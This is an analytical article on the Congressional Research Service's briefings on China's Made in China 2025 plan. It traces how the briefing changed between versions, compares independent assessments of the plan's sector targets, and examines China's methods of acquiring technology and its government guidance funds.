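# Karen M. Sutter's Congressional Research Service analysis of "Made in China 2025"

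## The briefing, its author and its versions

Made in China 2025 (MIC2025) is an industrial plan that China's State Council, the country's highest executive body, issued in May 2015. It names ten advanced manufacturing sectors in which Chinese firms are to catch up with foreign rivals and then lead, and it aims to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. The plan became a main target of the US tariffs of 2018. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress, summarizes it in a two-page briefing numbered IF10964. Karen M. Sutter, a specialist in Asian trade and finance at CRS, has been the briefing's named author since 2020. Her latest revision, *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies*, is dated June 1, 2026.

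Many Chinese factories assembled goods for foreign companies, and the plan's central aim was to create an economy that "increasingly invents the products it makes", as Sutter put it in the Congressional Research Service's *"Made in China 2025" Industrial Policies* (2020). The plan has three milestones. By 2025 China was to raise the quality, productivity and inventiveness of its manufacturing, use less energy and fewer resources, and have firms able to compete worldwide. By 2035 it is to make major technological breakthroughs, lead innovation in particular industries and set global standards. By 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic of China (PRC), it is to lead the world in manufacturing. Sutter's description of the 2035 goal also includes development "on par with global industry" at "an intermediate level", which is hard to parse. The goal is clearer in the 2018 version of the briefing.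 China is to reach an intermediate level among the world's manufacturing powers.

### A research staff that makes no recommendations

CRS began in 1914 as a reference unit inside the Library of Congress, after Senator Robert LaFollette and Representative John M. Nelson, both of Wisconsin, got a provision for it into a spending law. For half a century its staff mostly supplied facts and passed on other people's research. A 1970 law gave the unit its present name and required it to do more analysis of its own. In a guide to its place in American lawmaking, the Congressional Research Service (2011) explains that Congress pays for such a body because the executive branch, with more than 2.75 million employees, usually knows more than the legislature does. If Congress depended on the executive branch for information, it could in practice become that branch's captive.

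CRS works for all members of both houses, whatever their party, and according to the same guide it "makes no legislative or other policy recommendations to Congress". Other advisers on China do make recommendations, including the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which produced the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) and has had a mandate since 2000 to propose laws and administrative action where it sees fit.

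Sutter's briefing is an In Focus, a format that outlines a subject for members of Congress and their aides in about two pages. CRS revises these briefings on no fixed schedule. The library record for one on housing, McCarty's *The Section 8 Housing Choice Voucher Program* (2023), lists it as "updated irregularly". According to the same record, the CRS website offers all versions since 2018, as Public Law 115-141 provides, so anyone can see how a briefing has changed.

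The ban on recommendations shapes how Sutter writes. She usually attributes worries about China to others. She reports that "some Members of Congress" fear for US technological leadership and that industry groups complain of distorted competition. Her last paragraphs list, but do not answer, questions that Congress "may deliberate". But she makes some claims in her own voice. She writes that the Chinese state directs and funds firms to acquire foreign technology, and that China's stress on "indigenous" innovation, the policy of building its own technology, obscures how far the state owns and controls those firms.

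### From Morrison to Sutter

Wayne M. Morrison, also a specialist in Asian trade and finance, wrote the earlier text. His version 3, *The Made in China 2025 Initiative: Economic Implications for the United States* (Congressional Research Service, 2018), opens with China's incomplete move to a free market as a source of trade friction. Morrison gives the "middle-income trap" as one reason China wanted the plan. In this trap, a low-income country grows fast after reforms, reaches a middle income, and then slows or stalls because the sources of its growth are exhausted. China had reason to fear this because it had high corporate debt, severe pollution and a declining working-age population.

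Morrison also discusses criticism of US policy at length. The Trump administration had imposed its tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government respond to unfair foreign trade practices. Many American business groups shared the administration's aim but disliked its use of tariffs. The tariffs covered some information and communications products, a category in which China supplied 60% of US imports, worth $156 billion in 2017. Morrison quotes the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which argued that blanket tariffs on such goods would likely harm US investment and productivity. He also raises the concern that punishing China might lead its government to intervene more in the economy.

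Version 4, the Congressional Research Service's *The Made in China 2025 Initiative* (2019), keeps nearly all of this. It reports critics as saying only that the plan's domestic content goals (targets for the share of Chinese demand that Chinese producers should meet) "may" violate World Trade Organization rules, rather than that they appear to. Morrison also added that China's state-controlled media seemed to have cut back their references to the plan over the previous two years.

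Morrison alone signed that version, in April 2019. Version 5, dated August 11, 2020, is Sutter's, so she took over the briefing between those dates. Texas A&M University's library catalogue record, Sutter (2019), *"Made in China 2025" industrial policies*, misleadingly lists Sutter as main author of a series that starts in 2019, probably because the cataloguers worked from a later title page.

Sutter's background is in business and national security. Her biography at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, describes more than 30 years of work on US policy in Asia. She led the research and consulting division of the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, and directed the Asia program of the Atlantic Council. In government she was a senior China analyst at the CIA and then an adviser at the Treasury, where her work included investment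 security, which covers screening foreign purchases of American firms. She also directed strategy and analysis at the Air Force's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis. She speaks Mandarin and has worked and studied in Beijing and Taipei. The briefing's chart of domestic content goals comes from her former employer, the Business Council, but she did not introduce this source, which Morrison had used in 2018.

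The August 2020 version has a different focus. Sutter writes in the first sentence that China seeks "global civilian and military leadership in advanced and emerging technologies", and in the second that the Chinese state is paying firms to obtain foreign expertise and intellectual property. She replaced the discussion of the middle-income trap and the costs of the tariffs with a list of the methods China uses to support its firms and bring in foreign know-how. Neither topic returns in the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2026 versions, and every revision since 2020 has kept the list.

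Her career may explain some of this, but US policy had also changed. By the summer of 2020 the administration was restricting the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, tightening export controls and bringing a Taiwanese chip factory to Arizona, and she covers all three. Sutter also explains how China's state investment funds operate, which Morrison said little about, but she leaves out most of Morrison's useful material on what the tariffs might cost American buyers.

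### What each revision changed

In the Congressional Research Service's *"Made in China 2025" Industrial Policies* (2022), dated December 22, 2022, Sutter rewrote the opening around China's wish for "a global economic and technology leadership position" and mostly replaced "Chinese firms" with "PRC firms". She tied MIC2025 to an older science plan, for 2006 to 2020, and to the fourteenth Five-Year Plan, the national economic plan for 2021 to 2025. She added the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, with which Congress backed the American semiconductor industry, and dropped most of the detail about Huawei and Arizona. She also sharpened her account of indigenous innovation, now saying that it often meant acquiring foreign technology and recasting it as Chinese. This version was published with a word processor's formatting notes still in the margins and some law numbers printed twice. The Congressional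 Research Service's *"Made in China 2025" Industrial Policies* (2023), version 10, dated March 10, 2023, is almost the same text without these errors.

Version 11 followed on December 12, 2024, under a slightly different title, the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and Industrial Policies* (2024). It mainly adds a "Market Effects" section, where Sutter first sets out which industries China has come to lead and where it has been slower. It also changes "Many Members of Congress" to "Some Members" when describing who had expressed concern, without giving a reason.

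She also removed the names of outside studies and China's response to criticism, both of which had helped readers judge the case for themselves. Since 2020 the briefing had cited one study each from the US Chamber of Commerce, the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Sutter replaced these with unnamed "U.S. and foreign industry groups". In 2018 Morrison had reported Chinese officials' argument that the plan was transparent, open and nondiscriminatory and that its content figures were goals, not mandates. Sutter kept this argument in 2020, reduced it in 2022 to a remark that PRC officials call the policies fair, and dropped it in 2024. The Congressional Research Service says it examines "all sides of an issue". Two pages leave little room for that, but the earlier versions came closer by including China's response.

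The revision of June 2026, version 14, is the most thorough since 2020. The title no longer ends with "Issues for Congress", although the briefing still has a section of that name. A longer section on "Advancements and Gaps" replaced "Market Effects", and the content goals now appear in a sentence instead of a chart. Sutter added a discussion of the fifteenth Five-Year Plan and a fourth question for Congress, on Chinese investment in the United States. She removed the totals for the state investment funds, the passage on the Communist Party's congress and the line about moving from assembling goods to inventing them.

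Some of her claims also became more cautious. In 2024 she called the scale of the Chinese effort "unprecedented" in its state funding, its ambitions and its targeting of foreign capabilities, but she dropped the word in 2026. She also changed her statement that indigenous innovation "often involves" taking over foreign technology to say that it "can involve" this. On defence she went further, adding that the industries and technologies in China's plans reflect civilian and military priorities developed together.

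Version 14 still appears to be current in early December 2026. The numbering has gaps (versions 12 and 13 fall between December 2024 and June 2026), so some changes may be a little older than the text where they appear here.

Some errors have carried over from version to version. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 texts place the Communist Party's 20th Congress in November 2022, but it met in Beijing from October 16 to 22. That error remained until Sutter cut the passage in 2026. All of Sutter's versions, including the 2026 one, cite "P.L. 116-801" as the law that strengthened the review of foreign investment. No such law exists, because the 116th Congress passed fewer than 400 public laws. In 2019, Morrison had correctly cited Public Law 115-232, which covers both investment review and export controls. Neither error affects the argument, but an aide could not find the statute using Sutter's citation.

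### How others have reported it

News outlets and law firms have tended to present the briefing as advice. In March 2023 the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily ran a story headed *Need to Review Export Controls and Other Strategies Toward China* and reported that CRS had called for such a review. Sutter had written that Congress "might examine" how well export controls and other tools work. The newspaper also credited CRS with the finding that China systematically acquires advanced technology to control the most profitable parts of global supply chains. Sutter had quoted that judgement from the Mercator Institute, which made it in 2016, and had named the institute as her source. The story's point about cheap state capital for Chinese chip firms came from the OECD, which Sutter had also quoted by name.

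The American trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the same text more carefully. But it presented Sutter's questions as "options for Congress" and wrongly said she concluded that lawmakers may want additional measures to protect US technological leadership.

The June 2026 version drew at least two notices. Targeted News Service, which distributes government documents to subscribers, issued excerpts on June 3 and named Sutter as the author. Legis1, a company that sells political data, published a long commentary that went well beyond the briefing. It discussed the implications for Republicans, Democrats and the Trump administration, which Sutter does not, and declared that the debate over whether to take China's industrial strategy seriously was over. It also counted semiconductors among the plan's successes, though Sutter calls progress there "mixed". She writes that China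 has built a market in mature-node chips, the older and larger kind that most electronic devices use, but lags in advanced logic chips and still relies on foreign firms for the machines that make them.

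## The ten sectors, the self-sufficiency targets and the place of AI

Sutter gives the plan's ten sectors only in a chart. Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, a staff study for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, list them in more detail:

1. next-generation information technology, including chips, communications equipment and software
2. high-end computer-controlled machine tools, and robots
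3. aircraft, space equipment and drones
4. offshore engineering equipment and high-tech ships
5. advanced rail equipment
6. energy-saving and "new energy" vehicles, mainly electric ones
7. electrical equipment, including solar and wind power
8. agricultural machinery
9. new materials
10. biopharmaceuticals and high-performance medical devices

In the June 2026 version from the Congressional Research Service, Sutter writes that China wants to lead in every part of global value chains, and wants PRC firms to make a larger share of inputs and finished goods at home and worldwide. This combines three separate aims: replacing imports, replacing foreign firms inside China, and leading the world at every stage of production. China can achieve one without the others. Since 2021, it has exported more computer-controlled machine tools than it has imported, but many of those exports come from foreign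 companies that moved production to China. Two Japanese firms and a German one hold 69% of the Chinese market. In rail, equipment imports fell by 62% between 2015 and 2023, and a Chinese state firm, CRRC, now builds the trains. Yet overseas sales bring in only 16% of the industry's rolling stock revenue, against a goal of 40%.

The domestic content goals in Sutter's text are mostly about replacing foreign firms. For 2025 to 2030, they are 90% or more for agricultural machinery and basic materials; 80% for advanced ships, electric vehicles, batteries, medical device components, mobile devices and high-performance computers; and 70% for industrial robots and advanced medical devices. She gives no figure for chips, and she no longer credits the numbers to the US-China Business Council. The figure for ships may be slightly off, because Blaugher and colleagues found an 80% goal for key equipment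 on ships, not the ships themselves.

### Goals or mandates

Most of the specific targets come from the Green Book, a technology roadmap that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2015), a government body, published online about five months after the plan. According to Blaugher and colleagues, it contains over 250 targets, and an advisory body drew it up with 48 academics and more than 400 industry experts and representatives. The Chinese government calls it non-binding. Chinese officials made the same point about the plan as a whole, saying its content goals "are not mandates", in a reply that Sutter included in the August 2020 version of the Congressional Research Service report but later dropped.

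*Made in China 2025* (2015), issued by China's State Council, sets twelve headline indicators for manufacturing, such as research spending, patents, labour productivity and energy use. None of them is a market share. Its stated principle is that the market leads and the government guides. For chips, the Green Book sets no explicit self-sufficiency target. It projects the size of the industry and its market, and later assessors have treated the projection as a goal.

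But the State Council itself set one broad self-sufficiency target, which was for China to supply 40% of its core components and key basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The council addressed the plan to provincial governments and ministries and told them to carry it out "conscientiously". Ma Kai, then a vice premier, publicly endorsed the Green Book, which is one reason Blaugher and colleagues say observers broadly regard it as semi-official. Officials also backed the aim with money, and from 2015 to 2019 an electric vehicle qualified for central government subsidies only if its battery was made in China.

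The officials' reply seems right about the percentages' formal status but misleading about their effect. A hospital or carmaker was probably free to miss the targets, but the officials who handed out subsidies and contracts knew what to aim for, and foreign suppliers could lose business without any mandate.

### Where AI comes in

Artificial intelligence (AI) is not one of the ten sectors. Sutter does not use the term outside the chart of sectors in the August 2020, December 2022, March 2023, December 2024 or June 2026 versions. In *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025) describe AI as "an area not originally part of" the plan.

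Made in China 2025 came close to including AI. At the start of the plan, China's State Council lists the technologies in which countries were seeking breakthroughs: 3D printing, mobile internet, cloud computing, big data, bioengineering, new energy and new materials. The list omits AI, but the plan's main direction is "intelligent manufacturing", which includes robots and machine tools that can sense their surroundings and make decisions. Planners soon included AI, next to cloud computing and big data, in the *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated.

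Sutter's briefing covers AI only through hardware, namely chips, high-performance computers and industrial robots. The connection between AI and this hardware has grown stronger since 2015, because training and running AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips. Sutter does not discuss how good Chinese AI is or how widely Chinese firms use it.

Readers looking for AI by name have to turn to a companion briefing that Sutter cites, the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (IF13204, April 16, 2026). Its table of 14 industrial priorities includes an entry for AI, which covers robotics, intelligent vehicles, drones, machinery and brain-computer interfaces. AI models and their use in industry are listed under "Digitalization" instead, with 6G, quantum technology and national computing and data infrastructure. According to the briefing, China also wants to create a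 global AI organization, along with regulatory frameworks and technical standards.

In the table, AI looks mostly like a branch of machinery, but other readers of the plan give it a larger role. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous Five-Year Plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls AI "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". He points to computing clusters, training data, AI agents and a line about exploring artificial general intelligence.

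This Five-Year Plan runs from 2026 to 2030, as Triolo writes and as Cheng (2025) reported in *China to boost AI, robotics, and ICT in 15th Five-Year Plan* for the state-run *China Daily*. Both CRS briefings date it 2025 to 2030. Sutter had dated the previous plan 2021 to 2025, so on CRS's dates the two plans overlap by a year.

### How Sutter's verdict moved

In the December 2024 version of the Congressional Research Service analysis, Sutter described China as a global leader in solar panels, electric vehicles, drones, shipbuilding and high-speed rail. Progress had been slower in aerospace, agricultural equipment and robotics. China had made gains in chips but still depended on foreign tools, research and advanced production.

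Her Congressional Research Service analysis of June 2026 rates China's progress more favourably and is more exact about what China lacks. It adds communications equipment and advanced marine equipment to the fields China leads. It keeps only aerospace as an example of slow progress and describes medical devices and chips as "mixed". Agricultural equipment is now among the goods whose production China has "mostly localized". Robotics is no longer listed as slow either, but Sutter writes elsewhere that China "still has capability gaps" in it. She also writes that China relies on foreign firms in areas including jet engines, machine tools, new materials, chipmaking equipment, scientific instruments and industrial software. In cars, it lags in combustion engines and in automotive systems and electronics.

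The new section opens by reporting that China had about 29% of world manufacturing output in 2023, compared with about 16% for the United States and 33% for the United States and European Union together. This is weak evidence about the plan. Blaugher and colleagues put China's share at 25.9% in 2015 and 28.8% in 2023, a rise of about three points, and it has edged down since a peak in 2021. Output share also measures only the size of China's industry, which was already the world's largest when the plan began. The State Council's complaint was that this industry was "large but not strong".

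### Four cases

Measured against the targets, the chip results are the worst. The Green Book's projection implied that China would meet half of its own demand by 2020, but it met 16.6%. For chipmaking equipment, the corresponding figures are 50% by 2020 and 16% in late 2024. Blaugher and colleagues think these shortfalls are a poor measure of China's progress, because the projections rested on very optimistic assumptions about the state of the industry in 2015. China's share of world capacity for mature-node logic chips rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. Many analysts think China is at least two years behind the leaders in advanced chips, and US export controls have probably added to the delay. This evidence fits Sutter's description of the results as "mixed".

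In electric vehicles, by contrast, Chinese brands exceeded their target, with about 91% of the domestic market in 2024 against a goal of 80%. Blaugher and colleagues estimated this share from sales figures. Buyers worldwide bought 17 million electric vehicles that year, 11 million of them in China. Chinese brands sold 62% of the world total, or about 10.5 million, including a little over 562,000 abroad. The remaining 10 million or so make up 91% of the Chinese market. Small errors in this estimate would not change the finding that the brands passed 80%. However, overcapacity and price competition have left most Chinese makers of electric vehicles and batteries unprofitable.

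Chinese hospitals were to buy 70% of their high-value medical equipment from domestic producers. By 2024 the domestic share was 52% for life support equipment, 46% for in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) and 26% for medical imaging. Many high-end parts, such as X-ray tubes, still come only from foreign companies. But the share of CT scanners from GE, Philips and Siemens fell from 87% in 2015 to 63% in 2022. Drugs, which belong to the same sector, did much better. The plan called for 20 to 30 innovative drugs in commercial production by 2025, and Chinese regulators approved 26 in 2022 alone. Sutter does not mention this success, and lists biotechnology among the remaining gaps.

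Sutter's two versions describe agricultural machinery differently, first as "slower" and later as "mostly localized", and she does not explain the change. New events probably don't explain it, because domestically produced equipment had 90% of the Chinese market in both 2016 and 2023, short of the Green Book's 95% target. Chinese producers are weaker at the high end, where they were supposed to win 60% of sales. Foreign brands still hold about 80% of that segment, and buyers still import most tractors above 200 horsepower. Sutter could defend either phrase, since "slower" describes the high-end machines and "mostly localized" describes the total, but an aide who compares the two versions would think that Chinese farm machinery had caught up in 18 months.

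### Why the assessors disagree

The Commission's staff mainly ask whether China hit its targets. Boullenois and colleagues instead rate each sector on whether China depends less on imports, whether it depends less on foreign firms, whether its firms lead in technology, and whether they can compete worldwide. The table compares the two assessments.

| Sector | Targets (Blaugher and colleagues) | Imports (Boullenois and colleagues) | Foreign firms | Technology | Competitiveness |
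|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Missed (chips only) | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Machine tools and robots | Mostly missed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Weak |
| Aerospace | Space mostly met, aircraft missed | Weak | Weak | Weak | Mixed |
| Ships and marine equipment | Mostly met | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Strong |
| Rail | Speed met, overseas sales missed | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
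| Vehicles | Met | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Electrical equipment | Mostly met | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Agricultural machinery | Mostly missed | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| New materials | Unclear | Not rated | Weak | Weak | Mixed |
| Drugs and medical devices | Drugs met, devices mostly missed | Weak | Weak | Mixed | Mixed |

Assessments of rail depend on whether they measure progress against the target or the strength of the industry. China built so much track at home that overseas sales could hardly reach 40% of the total, so it missed the target even though Rhodium rates it strong on every count. Assessments of vehicles differ because Rhodium includes cars with combustion engines, where Chinese firms are weaker, while the Commission's scorecard covers electric and other new energy vehicles. For agricultural machinery, Rhodium gives weight to gains at the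 cheap end of the market, while the Commission's staff focus on the expensive end.

A third study, of technological self-sufficiency, came from the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China. According to Blaugher and colleagues, it found that China had become a technological leader in shipbuilding, new energy vehicles and electrical equipment but still relied significantly on foreign suppliers in the other seven sectors. In 2024, the *South China Morning Post* counted more than 260 targets and reported that China had met 86% of them.

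The Commission staff conclude that China broadly succeeded in half of the sectors, but a stricter count would give three clear successes, the same three as the EU Chamber's: vehicles, electrical equipment and ships. The staff also count space equipment, and drugs and medical devices. Space equipment is only part of a sector in the plan, which also includes aircraft, and China missed every aircraft target the staff list. China also missed two of the three targets for medical devices.

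Sutter does not say which measure she uses to judge the plan. She discusses leadership in terms of the world market, localization in terms of production in China, and gaps in terms of dependence on foreign firms. All three are useful to Congress, but her verdict cannot be used to score the plan.

### How much the plan caused

Some of the best results were already well under way before 2015. Chinese yards delivered 5% of the world's ships by tonnage in 1999, 36% in 2015 and 53% in 2024. Chinese wind turbine makers already had more than 95% of their home market in 2015. The government had been promoting electric vehicles since at least 2007. Boullenois and colleagues trace China's industrial policy back decades, with a turn towards "indigenous innovation" in 2006, and treat MIC2025 as an acceleration of that policy. The Green Book generally based its targets on market forecasts, so strong industries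 could meet them with little help from the plan.

Drones make it harder to credit the targets for China's industrial gains, because the Chinese company DJI succeeded without a numerical one. The Green Book sets only vague, qualitative goals for drones, yet DJI had half of the North American market in 2015 and now has almost 70% of the world market. DJI did receive state subsidies and investment, so state support may still have helped.

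The plan's effect is easier to believe in sectors where the change came after 2015. Solar is the clearest example in electrical equipment, according to Blaugher and colleagues: Chinese firms had 47% of world solar manufacturing in 2015 and now have at least 80% of every stage of the supply chain. Chinese producers' share of the domestic carbon fibre market rose from 12.5% to over 60% in eight years. In industrial robots, Chinese firms raised their share of the home market from 18% to 52%. That was short of China's 70% target, but the change was far greater than in wind power, where China met its target.

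None of this proves what would have happened without the plan, since older policies continued and Chinese demand was growing anyway. In Rhodium's interviews, people in many of the industries said that discrimination against foreign firms grew after 2015 and focused more on high technology, which offers some support for a real effect. Boullenois and colleagues tie a "remarkable surge" in industrial capability directly to the plan. They also report "profound waste", as local governments backed duplicate projects, and note that productivity growth across the economy stagnated over the same decade. Sutter covers some of these problems when she writes about overcapacity and reliance on exports, but she doesn't mention the stagnation in productivity growth.

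## How the state supports firms and acquires technology

Sutter lists six ways China supports its own firms and obtains foreign technology. They include both ordinary business deals and outright pressure. She describes each in a few sentences, which is rarely enough to explain it.

### The six approaches

China offers foreign firms tax breaks for investing in production and research there. It also uses technical standards, patent rules, competition law and public purchasing to get them to share know-how and buy from PRC suppliers. The June 2026 version of the Congressional Research Service report adds that China restricts access to its market once domestic products become viable. One important tax break lets a company deduct its research spending twice. Boullenois and colleagues (2025) explain that companies based in China can claim it unless they work in an excluded sector. Public purchasing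 favors domestic suppliers more directly. Chinese airlines, most of them state-owned, have bought no foreign regional jets since deliveries of the Chinese C909 began in 2015, although the C909 has worse range and fuel consumption than comparable models. Blaugher and colleagues report that Embraer of Brazil closed its Chinese plant as a result.

The second approach is the forced joint venture, a company that a foreign firm must own jointly with a local partner. The foreign firm brings the designs and the engineers, and the partner learns from them. In most cases, Sutter writes, the partner is a state firm or the government itself. Her account of the formal rules is out of date for manufacturing. She still writes in the 2026 briefing, with no exception for manufacturing, that regulations and informal practices "require a foreign firm to partner with a PRC entity". But DiPippo, Sine and Lenain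 (2026), in *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the research organisation RAND, report that China ended its ownership caps for passenger car makers in 2022 and removed its last formal restrictions on foreign investors in manufacturing in 2024. Tesla owns its Shanghai plant outright. Limits remain in services such as telecommunications, and informal pressure is harder to measure.

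Sutter's discussion of "government subsidies" covers only government guidance funds, which invest state and other money in industries the state has chosen. They pay for research in China and takeovers abroad, often in return for a stake or a board seat. She leaves out cheap bank credit, which is probably the largest subsidy. DiPippo and colleagues cite an OECD database in which the benefit of below-market borrowing was worth more than 2% of Chinese firms' revenue in 2023, by far the largest kind of support it measures. Members of the US Chamber of Commerce surveyed by Boullenois and colleagues for their 2025 report also thought easy credit had helped their Chinese competitors, as had direct subsidies and biased purchasing rules.

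The fourth approach is to buy foreign companies. A PRC firm that buys one gets its patents, staff and business contacts together. In the 2020 version of the Congressional Research Service report, Sutter wrote that the acquisitions "appear to build" Chinese capabilities, but by March 2023 she had dropped "appear to". She does not say how many of the funds buy companies abroad. Probably only a minority do, because local governments run most of the funds and commonly require them to invest in local firms.

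PRC firms license foreign designs for a fee, and they import equipment, such as American chipmaking tools, to do work that Chinese machines cannot yet do. Sutter groups open-source projects with these channels, citing RISC-V, an open standard for processor design, the Open Compute Project, which shares designs for data centre hardware, and the O-RAN Alliance, which promotes open standards for mobile networks. Chinese firms belong to all three. The projects are set up for members to share technology, so nobody has to sell or surrender it.

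The last approach is recruitment. China encourages emigrants to return and firms to hire foreigners, and many PRC technology companies run research centres in the United States. Blaugher and colleagues credit returning scientists with building several large Chinese biotech companies, including BeiGene and WuXi AppTec. Sutter adds that many PRC nationals take part in federally funded American research in fields that overlap with the plan. She doesn't say how much technology reaches China this way, and participation alone doesn't show that any was transferred.

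### Sale, pressure and theft

Sutter mentions theft separately from the six approaches, in a sentence on the "tactics" that the plan has encouraged, where it appears between joint venture requirements and state-funded takeovers. How much choice the owner of a technology has depends on how it is acquired. In a voluntary sale, the owner sets a price and can refuse without penalty. Under pressure, the owner can still refuse but may lose the Chinese market. In a theft, the owner has no choice. The difference matters to Congress because a law against hacking does not stop a company from selling willingly.

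Theft can be hard to distinguish from legitimate technology transfer. China built its nuclear industry partly on designs from the American company Westinghouse, some "voluntarily transferred" and others stolen, according to Blaugher and colleagues. In medical imaging, several Chinese engineers left a Siemens plant in China and founded United Imaging, now the country's leading manufacturer. Boullenois and colleagues report that Siemens tried and failed to bring a case against them in Chinese courts for intellectual property theft. Depending on the facts, this was either theft or skilled workers changing jobs in the ordinary way.

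Sutter has also changed how she describes the government's role in IP theft. In 2020 she wrote of "state-directed IP theft", and she repeated the charge in the Congressional Research Service version of March 2023. In the December 2024 and 2026 versions she writes only "IP theft", which leaves out the state's role, and she gives no reason for the change.

### The argument about indigenous innovation

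Sutter uses these methods to support a larger claim about "indigenous innovation". Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The state directs and funds PRC firms to acquire foreign technology where China has gaps.
2. The firms absorb this technology and adapt it.
3. They may later present the result as their own.
4. The policy therefore hides how far the state owns and controls the firms, and what part they play in its plans.

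Sutter's conclusion that China's approach obscures the state's role does not follow from her premises. A firm that relabels a foreign gearbox hides where the design came from, but not who owns the factory. The argument also needs the premise that state ownership is hard to trace, which Sutter used to supply. In 2020 and 2023 she wrote that China promotes "diverse forms of state ownership and control". She also cited a 2019 OECD study of the chip industry, which, in her summary, found that the state's role was more pervasive than formal ownership showed, because its shareholdings and funding were opaque. By December 2024 she had removed both points, but had also made the claim firmer by changing "may obscure" to "obscures".

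In 2026 Sutter added that the policy hides how much Chinese firms have gained from foreign ties, and this does follow from relabelling. Newer evidence also supports the original conclusion. DiPippo and colleagues describe "golden shares", stakes of 1 or 2% that state bodies have taken in ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Weibo. The stakes are financially trivial but come with special rights such as vetoes and board seats, so a list of shareholders would understate the state's power.

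Sutter changed "often involves" to "can involve" in her claim about foreign technology. The new wording is easier to defend, because one example would make it true, but it gives Congress no idea of the scale. "Adaptation" is also a broad word that can cover more than copying. In solar power, foreigners developed the underlying technology, but Blaugher and colleagues credit Chinese firms with improvements in the production process that helped them dominate the industry.

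### High-speed rail and advanced chips

High-speed rail fits the three premises well. China approved a plan for a national network in 2004 and invited Kawasaki, Bombardier, Alstom and Siemens to bid for contracts over the next two years. Each had to work with a Chinese manufacturer. According to Boullenois and colleagues, the policy's principles were to import advanced technology, design and build trains jointly with foreign partners, and develop a Chinese brand. The foreign companies agreed because they saw a once-in-a-century chance to profit from the new lines. By 2009 domestic manufacturers had about 85% of the Chinese market. CRRC, the state-owned train maker, now competes with the foreign companies that taught China's industry, and has launched its own train, which can exceed 450 kilometres an hour.

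But the state's role was public. The tenders required Chinese partners, and CRRC is openly state-owned. The transfer also took place about ten years before MIC2025, so it can't be a result of the plan.

China could not repeat this in advanced chips. A few foreign companies had the best technology, and Chinese export factories depended on their products. According to Blaugher and colleagues, Chinese policymakers were therefore unwilling to close the market to foreign chips to force a technology transfer, and they could not compel the leading firms to bring their most valuable production to China. Many of these firms did build less advanced plants there, which may have helped China's rise in mature-node chips. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted what China can buy. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC still produced a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei using older foreign machines that the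 controls did not cover, but this was significantly less efficient.

The two industries differed mostly in China's bargaining power. China could offer rail suppliers an enormous building programme and had several to choose from, whereas it needed chip sellers at least as much as they needed China. Sutter writes that China uses its buying power to press for technology in "many sectors", which is fair, but she does not explain when this works.

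### How a guidance fund works

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a CSET study of Chinese-language sources, describes how central, provincial and local government agencies set up guidance funds to promote an industry or a region. The agency sets a target for the fund's size and contributes part of the money, typically 20 to 30%, from its own budget. It then seeks the rest, known as "social capital", from other investors. These are often state-owned companies and banks, although the term suggests private money. To attract them, the agency may give up some of its own returns or agree to cover their losses.

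Most funds are limited partnerships. A general partner runs the fund and picks its investments, while the limited partners put up money and share the gains or losses. The general partner may be a state investment company or an outside professional, and officials often have a say in individual deals. The fund buys shares in companies or invests in smaller funds that do. If all goes well, it sells the shares at a profit when a company lists on the stock exchange or finds a buyer. In theory, this has two advantages over a grant: investors with their own money at stake will choose carefully, and young companies get funding that doesn't need to produce a quick return.

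The funds often provide less patient capital than that. DiPippo and colleagues cite research showing that more than half of local funds contractually required start-ups to buy back their shares if they missed revenue or listing targets, which makes the investment similar to a loan. Most funds also ran for only six or seven years, while many advanced technology firms need 12 to 15.

The best-known fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", created in 2014 to support chipmakers. Its first round raised almost 19 billion yuan more than its target of 120 billion. Wei, Ang and Jia, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, count it among the most successful funds, with a return of 125% in five years. The finance ministry, a state development bank's investment arm and the state tobacco company held almost two-thirds of it, and a Chinese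 commentator quoted by Luong and colleagues says that no private capital took part in the first round. In 2022 senior managers were accused of embezzlement and of steering billions to favoured firms.

### Counting the funds

Sutter's totals for these funds have changed between versions. In 2020 she wrote that an estimated 1,800 funds linked to MIC2025 were "collectively valued at $426 billion" as of March 2018, but she did not say whether this was the amount raised or the target. From 2022 to 2024, the briefing instead gave a target of $1.5 trillion for almost 1,800 funds "tied to MIC2025", of which $627 billion, or about 42%, had been raised by early 2020. The 2026 version gives no total.

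Luong and colleagues report very similar figures for the same date, but theirs cover all guidance funds. Using data from the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO, they count 1,741 funds that had raised $672 billion, or 43% of their $1.55 trillion target. Both accounts are unlikely to be right, because practically every guidance fund in China would then have been tied to MIC2025, and some exist to support start-ups in general or to attract industry to a particular city. Boullenois and colleagues count far fewer funds focused on industries related to the plan, nearly 800 by 2017. Sutter may have attached the MIC2025 label to a total for all funds. Her $627 billion is also $672 billion with the last two digits swapped, which could be a slip or a coincidence. She names no source for her figures, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

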